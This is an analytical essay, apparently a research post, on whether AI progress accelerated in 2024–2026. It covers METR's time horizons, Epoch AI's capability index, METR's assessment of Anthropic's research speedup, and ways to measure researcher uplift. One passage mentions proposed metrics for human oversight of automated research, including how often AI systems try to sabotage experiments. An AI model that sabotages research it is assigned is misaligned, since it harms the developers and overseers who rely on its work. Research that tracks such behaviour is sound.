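The sigmoid also gives a testable prediction of where time horizons will level off. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve passing near it must level off below about four and a half hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, but the gap is too wide for the predicted plateau to look plausible.

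Their broader idea holds up better. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model, grows rapidly and then plateaus. While such a wave is rising, it looks like a lasting increase in slope. Their fit put the midpoint of the reasoning wave in June 2026, so data up to early 2026 could not rule out this explanation.

#### Tests that run out

By early 2026, the best models were solving most of METR's tasks, so the horizon estimates that determined the latest slope were the least precise.

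In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. The last point on its plot was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it had published no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR did not update the plot until November. If progress had sped up again that spring, the best-known public series would have had no new points to show it for about six months.

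The ECI avoids part of this problem because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks without discarding old scores. But Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. Since the ECI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, each new batch of results can also slightly change the scores of older models, though the most recent part of the trend is the most likely to change.

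### April 2026: eight curves

Epoch AI published the broadest public test of the 2024 acceleration on 16 April 2026. It applied its eight curves to the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, but that improves its score on this test only if it also improves its predictions.

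Faster-growing curves fit better than a straight line on every measure except WeirdML. Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had only made progress look faster. It reran the comparison with only record-setting models, with only the main releases of three large developers, and with daily values that don't depend on how often models come out. The main conclusions stayed the same.

In the pair of lines that predicted best, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. A line with a single bend can't represent a jump, so it may have to steepen before the jump to reach the higher scores that follow. The break that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024 could therefore reflect the jump that September. They note that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and that a straight line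 drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year.

If the change had been only a jump, progress would have returned to its old rate afterward. The steeper line for reasoning models is evidence against that, but Epoch AI decided to separate reasoning models from the others after seeing the results. An analyst in late 2024 would have had only a few reasoning models and no established reason to give them their own line. The ranking of curves is also informal. Epoch AI counts a curve among the best if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of trials that leave out some of the data, and it describes this as an approximate technique, not a statistical test.

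The cause of the 2024 acceleration is clearer than in most of the historical cases, but not fully settled. Within the same few months, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers expanded reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power to answer each question. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes. All of them could have happened without AI doing the research, so the acceleration is not in itself evidence of a feedback loop.

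#### The exception

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that developers have not focused recent training on the benchmark's conditions, which give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other is that the test may have been too weak to detect a break, since the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

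With only a year of data on the old trend, the minimum delay in the earlier example was nine months if there was only measurement error, and nearly four years if progress wandered. Epoch AI ran its test 19 months after o1-preview, so the straight line on WeirdML is weak evidence that progress there did not accelerate.

The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that work whose quality is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The three measures also share many models, so they are not independent confirmations of the acceleration.

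### November 2026: longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR's update of 20 November 2026 addressed both the shortage of long tasks and the focus on checkable ones. Kinniment and colleagues present it as evidence about abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America reports that some of these abilities are still improving exponentially. This is continued fast progress rather than a further acceleration, and it does not support the expectation that horizons would be levelling off by now.

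But models did poorly on the new tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who graded them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These tests are closer to the parts of research that are hardest to automate, such as choosing what to work on. But they have no history yet, and an acceleration can be seen only against an established rate of progress. Testing older models on the same tasks would shorten the wait, except where every model scores near zero, because the test then can't show whether the latest designs came any closer to being useful.

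## Evidence from inside Anthropic, October 2025 to November 2026

A second acceleration may have begun at Anthropic in October 2025. The first public sign came in April 2026, when one model scored far above the company's trend. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Researchers still disagree about how much of the speedup came from AI.

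### April 2026: one model and two slope ratios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. The company's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line on the AECI, and Mythos Preview was well above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope is 1.86 times as steep after the breakpoint as before it when the breakpoint is set at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, gives a ratio of about 4.3 when the breakpoint is set at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

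Mythos Preview was the only frontier model after Opus 4.6, so the ratio of 4.3 comes from a single two-month step. In those two months, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in eight or nine months at the old rate. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 spreads the same extra progress over more than four months, which lowers the ratio.

As a simplified example of the effect, suppose the old line rises by 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lie exactly on it, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. (Anthropic published this slope and lead soon afterward.) A line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 35 points a year steeper than the old one, but the best-fitting line through all three models is only 15 points a year steeper. The table also shows what happens if Mythos Preview's score is 3 points too high or too low, about one standard error.

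| Mythos Preview's lead over the old line | Slope ratio, break at Opus 4.5 | Slope ratio, break at Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 5.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 8.8 | 2.7 | 4.9 |

The published ratios differ a little from the middle row because real models scatter around the line. Both ratios come from the same high score, so they count as only one piece of evidence.

If the trend line had not changed, a model would land 5.8 points above it by chance only about once in 37 releases, or somewhat more often after accounting for uncertainty in the old line. But a one-off jump would produce the same score as a steeper slope. Anthropic believed that progress had sped up and attributed the bend to human research.

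### Opus 4.7 lands on the old line

Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 1.0 point above the old line. This could mean that research had not sped up, because faster research should have improved the Opus models too.

If the slope had risen at Opus 4.5 as the 1.86 ratio implies, both new models should have scored about 5 points above the old line. A rough calculation, using the formula for evidence from the section on CUSUM and a standard error of 3 points, multiplies the odds of the steeper slope by 6.3 for Mythos Preview's score and divides them by 2.3 for Opus 4.7's. Together, the two scores favour the steeper slope by less than three to one.

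This calculation treats the two models as comparable, which is doubtful because Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use and is probably much larger. If its size explains its lead, we would expect a smaller model to stay on the old line. Opus 4.7 is therefore evidence that the methods behind all of Anthropic's models were not yet improving much faster than before.

It is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research. Training takes time, and so does learning to use a new system well. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, take three to six months to show up in finished models. Opus 4.7 came out too soon for pretraining improvements made with Mythos Preview to show up in it.

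Anthropic's slope ratio did not change at all, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so did not advance the company's frontier.

### A contemporary assessment

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, weighed the evidence that spring. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded that it was too early to tell and considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's score:

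- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at that pace.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, so progress on such tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun.

Todd found the first two most plausible, partly because estimates of how much AI was helping researchers seemed too low to explain the jump.

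The argument that Anthropic was catching up came from a comparison with other companies. When outside analysts converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale, it was roughly on the industry trend. Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's own trend but close to the trend that included OpenAI's and Google's models, because Anthropic had been behind. Todd took the difference as a disagreement between two indices, but a commenter pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data.

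A change of leader can look like an acceleration in revenue data. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over the whole period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Much of the increase in the combined growth rate came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

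Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. On 28 May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, the next Opus release, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Seven weeks after the first sign, there was still no second data point to confirm it.

### What Anthropic reported over the summer

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which outsiders could use to judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and objected that its argument did not account for substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

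The public version of the August report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read, as less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

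The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but much less informative. A reader could not tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.2, which would be hard to distinguish from no change, or 1.9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about how close they were to the company's warning threshold.

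Public estimates rose over the following months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 in late September, and that the card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models implied about 1.7.

### METR's assessment

On 5 November, METR published the first detailed outside study of the question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

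METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Anthropic could also redact any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing all of this might not have settled the matter, because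 METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's main published measure is the AECI. It compares the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
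| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval excludes an unchanged rate, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.3 or 2.5. Few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest models, so the assumed distribution helps determine how far apart their scores are.

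According to METR, the figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic's catching up with the industry could also contribute, because if it was behind in 2025, adding competitors' models raises the starting point and makes the gain smaller.

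METR's overall judgment also drew on the redacted evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear goals and gradable results), though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not predicted a substantial acceleration. The AP's summary, that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast, is broader than the evidence supports, because METR did not establish that progress on open-ended work had doubled in speed.

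### Why the unreleased models mattered

Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone could support a different account, in which Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make this account hard to defend.

The next table shows the lead over the old trend in three possible cases, assuming an old rate of 15.5 points a year. In the first, the rate rises to 1.9 times the old one on 1 October 2025. In the second, Mythos Preview adds 5.8 points in April 2026 and nothing else changes. The third combines that jump with a rate 1.63 times the old one afterward, the slope ratio dprkay found after redrawing METR's chart.

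| Date | Steeper slope only | Jump only | Jump and moderately steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| October 2026 | 14 | 6 | 11 |
| April 2027 | 21 | 6 | 16 |
| October 2027 | 28 | 6 | 20 |

The three predictions are almost identical in April. By October, a jump alone implies a score 8 points lower than a steeper slope alone. A few precisely measured models could reveal that difference, but the interval for just one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was wider than 8 points. The unreleased models supplied more data points in the months when the predictions were diverging, and their scores kept rising further above the old line.

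METR plotted each of these models by the date it became available to most Anthropic employees. A public chart doesn't show a model until the company releases it, even if staff have been using it for research for months.

The additional data points are not all independent. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones and are probably different versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by less than 2 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. An error in measuring one version probably affects the other.

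The data also can't yet distinguish the first column from the third. In October 2026 they are only 3 points apart, about one standard error. dprkay accepts that METR has ruled out a jump alone, but suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, a straight line drawn from October 2025 would average over that change, dating the doubling too early and hiding that progress was still accelerating.

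### Did AI cause it?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

There is little public evidence for the 80% figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, a major alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. In the interviews, one researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Employees also reported in informal polls that AI made them much more productive, though METR gave these polls little weight. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research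 right now*, Cotra (2026) accepts that automation is probably the main cause but notes that the reasons for METR's view are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Some of the interview evidence suggests causes other than AI. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that does not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation. Steady hiring alone would not explain a steeper slope, because it was already contributing to the old rate. The number of researchers, or their effectiveness, would have to have grown faster than before.

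#### The same speedup, a year later

After METR's assessment, nostalgebraist posted the most developed alternative on a forum, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The argument starts from the industry-wide break of 2024, when progress on the ECI became 90% faster by Epoch AI's estimate. When the data are broken down by company, that acceleration came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and moved ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but public ECI data show one of about the same size in late 2025.

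The frontier is not moving at about four times its original rate, as it should be if AI-assisted research had doubled its speed a second time. Each company seems to have doubled its speed once, at different times. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning that OpenAI saw a year earlier. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 break, because they were not good enough at the time.

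This argument would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and why non-AI factors seemed important at the start. It is also consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

Timing is a difficulty for this argument, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The argument therefore works only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training much later than it adopted it. METR could have checked this, since it had data on the computing power used in each stage of training. It still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but the public cannot tell whether those data were the reason.

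The two views are also more compatible than they seem. METR's 80% applies to October 2026, while nostalgebraist's comparison concerns a break a year earlier. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have sustained it as the first effect faded. A chart of total progress would look much the same in either case.

#### A possible second break at OpenAI

In late November, METR analysed OpenAI's figures for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the trend in its chart bends around March 2026. If AI-assisted research caused the bend, OpenAI would have sped up again after its earlier reasoning speedup. That would contradict the claim that each company has sped up only once, and so weaken nostalgebraist's case.

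But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving that problem would let the company apply a backlog of ordinary human research and use computing power it had not been able to use well. gw does not regard this explanation as proven, but argues that other explanations must improve on it. Perplexity also measures something different from the ECI, so a bend in perplexity does not establish a second break in the ECI.

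### Observations that would separate the explanations

More scores from Anthropic will show whether the rate is still rising. A feedback loop should make progress accelerate further, unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gain. A one-time benefit from reinforcement learning should eventually run out. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes up too large a share of computing power for that share to double again. A steady rate at twice the old level would be less informative, because OpenAI's faster trend also stayed roughly straight after 2024.

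If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should show a second break on the same index once its internal AI systems help its researchers as much as Anthropic's help theirs. If reasoning training is the cause, companies that adopted it late should each show one break, and its timing should depend on when the company expanded its own reinforcement learning, not on when it gained capable research agents.

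The Opus models could help separate the effect of Mythos Preview's size from that of better methods. Leaving out the Mythos models, dprkay found that the recent Opus line rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, so the smaller models are catching up. One reason may be *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. If so, the Opus line should flatten as it approaches the Mythos line. If Anthropic's methods are improving faster in general, the Mythos line should steepen too.

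Anthropic could test the reasoning explanation now by publishing how much reinforcement learning it used for each model and when. If that amount rose sharply in late 2025 and then levelled off while progress stayed fast, reasoning training would not explain the current rate well. METR's redacted evidence may already contain the answer.

### How long insiders and outsiders waited

The delays below count from 1 October 2025, an onset that METR could choose only in hindsight.

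| Date | Evidence | Who had it | Months since onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | One score far above the old trend | Everyone | 6 |
| August 2026 | Central estimate just below 2 | Anthropic and METR | 10 |
| Late September 2026 | Estimate of at least 1.5 | Everyone | 12 |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of 1.9 | Everyone, but with most of the key evidence redacted | 13 |

Insiders had a usable estimate after about 10 months, and outsiders had one after 12 or 13. As with the 2024 break, none of these estimates came from a fixed rule with a stated false-alarm rate. After 14 months, public model scores alone are still not enough, because they remain compatible with a jump.

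The minimum-delay formula gives similar figures. Suppose the rate rises from 15.5 points a year to 1.9 times that, and the standard error is 3 points. Suppose also that the analyst has 19 months of data on the old trend and accepts one false alarm in 20 years. With four frontier models a year, roughly the number Anthropic had been releasing, the minimum delay is 14 months if measurement error is the only noise. If unreleased models double the number of scores, the minimum delay falls to about 10 months. Insiders gain less from the extra scores if errors are shared across models, but they also see scores before release and have measures that outsiders lack, such as estimates of algorithmic progress.

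Attribution is taking longer than detection. METR gave its tentative answer after 13 months, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus by then. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post quoted by Brinsa that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much." Outsiders cannot check METR's answer, so for them the attribution delay is at least 14 months and growing.

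Counting from October 2025 may overstate that delay. If other factors started the acceleration and AI became the main cause only after Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, METR's answer came about seven months after that change. The total rate of progress can't show when one cause replaced another, so dating the start of the attribution delay requires measuring AI's contribution to research directly.

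## Measuring research automation directly

If AI is speeding up research, researchers' daily work should change before any capability trend does. The standard measure of this change is *research uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective output of human researchers. With an uplift of 2, a researcher gets two months' work done in one.

Uplift is also easier to detect than its effect on the trend, because the effect on the trend is smaller. Doubling every researcher's output might speed up overall progress by only about a fifth, for reasons explained below. With the inputs from the earlier examples, detecting a speedup this small would take at least 15 months if measurement error is the only noise, and at least five and a half years in the random-walk case. A trial with a few dozen participants could detect a doubling of output within months.

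### From research tasks to a steeper trend

AI first has to take over some research tasks, which lets researchers test more ideas. Some of those ideas turn into better algorithms, which a company then uses to train a model. Evaluators test the model, and analysts wait until they have enough scores to measure a new rate of progress.

The last steps are the slowest. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to reach a finished model, though improvements to later stages of training can arrive sooner. Testing adds a week or two. The minimum delay in detecting a near-doubling of speed at Anthropic was about 10 months with unreleased models and 14 without them. A sudden rise in uplift large enough to cause that near-doubling would therefore take roughly 13 to 20 months to confirm from the trend.

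Early stages of research can speed up without increasing the final output. In a comment on a note by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one reader reported testing more product ideas than before, and more quickly, but finding good ones about as often. An early indicator, such as the number of ideas tested, would have shown a speedup even though the final output had barely changed.

### Why uplift must be large before progress doubles

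Cotra worked backward from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In her model, a system's capability depends on its *effective compute* (the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), and researchers improve only the algorithms.

Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, with training compute and algorithmic efficiency each contributing a factor of three. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth into one, or growing 81-fold a year. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27-fold, which would take three years at its old rate. Algorithmic progress must therefore triple in speed to double the overall pace.

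Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic improvement is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling that speed without extra experiment compute takes a ninefold labour uplift. In general, the required uplift is

$$U = \left(1 + \frac{a}{s}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $a$ is the extra speed due to AI as a fraction of the old overall rate, $s$ is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and $\lambda$ is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. A doubling caused entirely by AI means $a = 1$.

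Cotra puts the required speedup in algorithms at 2.5 to 3 times. She widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. The wider range implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times. The table shows the uplift needed for a doubling under other assumptions.

| Share of past progress from algorithms | Labour's weight 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
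| All | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 21 |
| Half | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9 | 39 |

Labour's weight makes the most difference, and nobody has measured it well. The 0.55 column uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

All these figures also assume that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of experiment compute. If the two are strong complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, there may be no uplift large enough to double overall progress. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution (a standard measure of how easily one input replaces another) of one half, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of algorithmic improvement. Overall progress could then double only if all of it had come from better algorithms.

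The required uplift also depends on how much faster progress has become. If algorithms provided half of past progress and labour's weight is 0.5, METR's estimates (1.9 times the old rate, with 80% of the increase due to AI) require an uplift of 6. At 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, which METR also thought possible, the required uplift would be about 2 or 18.

#### Keeping up the faster pace

Those figures apply to the start of an acceleration. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now need an uplift of about 10.

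The required uplift can grow quickly. Suppose experiment compute triples each year and research staff grow by half. If the two have equal weights, total research input grows by a factor of 2.1 a year. Suppose also that this growth used to be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If algorithms improve twice as fast, the difficulty also grows twice as fast, and AI has to make up the difference. To sustain that pace, an initial uplift of 4 must reach 8.5 within six months. If algorithms improve three times as fast, an uplift of 9 must reach about 40 in the same time.

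Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her estimate. That fits the low end of this calculation, but fits the high end only if the faster pace began recently. The match is also weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Cotra's method calculates what uplift would explain the acceleration, so testing that explanation requires an independent measure of uplift, and self-reports are among the least reliable measures.

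### What companies could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking automated research. Several concern human oversight of AI, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Others relate to speed, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and how much computing power is needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

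Some of these metrics could move in a misleading direction. Chan and colleagues point out that as a company automates research, its researcher headcount might not fall until automation is nearly complete, and could even rise before then, because people become more valuable while they remain the bottleneck. A steady headcount is therefore weak evidence about uplift. Gains in computing efficiency are more directly relevant to progress, but either people or AI could have found the improvements. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics with different weaknesses.

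### Developer trials

A randomised trial can measure uplift without relying on anyone's opinion. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026), an update published in February, reported that the results had moved toward a speedup. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

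These intervals are narrow enough to detect a large uplift. For the new recruits, a doubling of speed would have been about 11 standard errors from zero. But METR considers the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI.

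Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts 70 of them to nine hours each and the other 30 to two hours each, which reduces the total time by 31%. If the developer withholds from the trial the 30 tasks that AI would help with most, the trial measures a reduction of only 10%.

This bias gets worse as AI improves, because people become less willing to work without it. A trial with this bias could keep finding a modest effect while the true effect was growing quickly. It is harder to tell whether the other flaws raise or lower the estimate. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count, and some chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI.

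#### Comparing two models

A trial that compares an old model with a new one doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

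Everyone worked on the same task, so participants could not select tasks that suited AI. But one task with an easily measured goal represents only a small part of research. The result also measures the gain from one model to the next, not the uplift over working without AI. Even if all research work sped up by 1.8 times, overall progress would be only about 17% faster, assuming that algorithms provide half of that progress and labour's weight is 0.5.

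### Staff surveys

Surveys are cheap and quick, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by a similar amount, so an alarm based on their opinions would have been false.

METR (2026) tried to reduce this problem in a survey published in May by asking separately about speed and value. Respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Gains in speed tend to be larger than gains in value because AI can greatly speed up tasks that people would otherwise not have bothered to do.

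On one question, worded the same way for each date, respondents estimated a value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The upward trend can be informative even if the estimates are too high, as long as the exaggeration stays the same. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's trial found a slowdown in the same months. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the groups and questions differed.

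Anthropic's surveys have been small. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people. In March 2026, according to gentic.news, the median respondent among 130 research staff said Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. The later informal reports of a twelvefold increase suggest that the figure tripled within months, though different people may have answered a different question.

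Anthropic also relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. It published only a summary of the answers. METR saw more of the evidence and concluded that the survey showed little about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

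### Code volume

Companies automatically record how much code their staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. In July, Kwa inferred researchers' uplift from this figure in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. If coding and other work count equally, an eightfold increase in code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

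This result hardly changes if other work is more of a bottleneck. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding, so they must have become far more than eight times as productive per hour of coding to produce eight times as much code. In one version of the model, they code 23 times as fast and spend only 17% of their time on it. They spend the hours saved on other work, and the uplift is still 2.75. If code can instead replace most other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and the uplift is about 3.

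The weaker assumption is that a line of code is still worth as much as before. AI may speed up the writing of unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write code that contributes little, because AI has made writing it easy or fun. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

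The table shows what the unadjusted code figures would mean for overall progress, given Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour and the assumption that half of past progress came from algorithms.

| Quarter | Code per person (2021–24 = 1) | Implied researcher uplift | Implied speed of algorithmic progress | Implied speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
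| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Spring 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The first row fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause of the acceleration when it began. The later rows are lower than METR's estimate for October 2026, which implies that AI alone had raised the speed of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Models lag the research behind them by three to six months, so the research for the autumn's models took place mostly in the spring, when code volume implies a factor of about 1.4. AI may also speed up work other than coding, but Kwa calculates that speeding up all other work by a factor of 1.3 would raise the uplift only from 2.8 to 3.2. If that does not explain the gap, either labour matters more than the table assumes or METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high.

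### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

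By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The index looks to have risen much more steeply than uplift plausibly could have, partly because it counts tasks that cross a threshold. If AI's role in many similar tasks grows gradually, they may all pass from "collaborating" to "leading" within a few months. Claude also rates how its own company uses Claude, and switching to a new rating model could change the figure.

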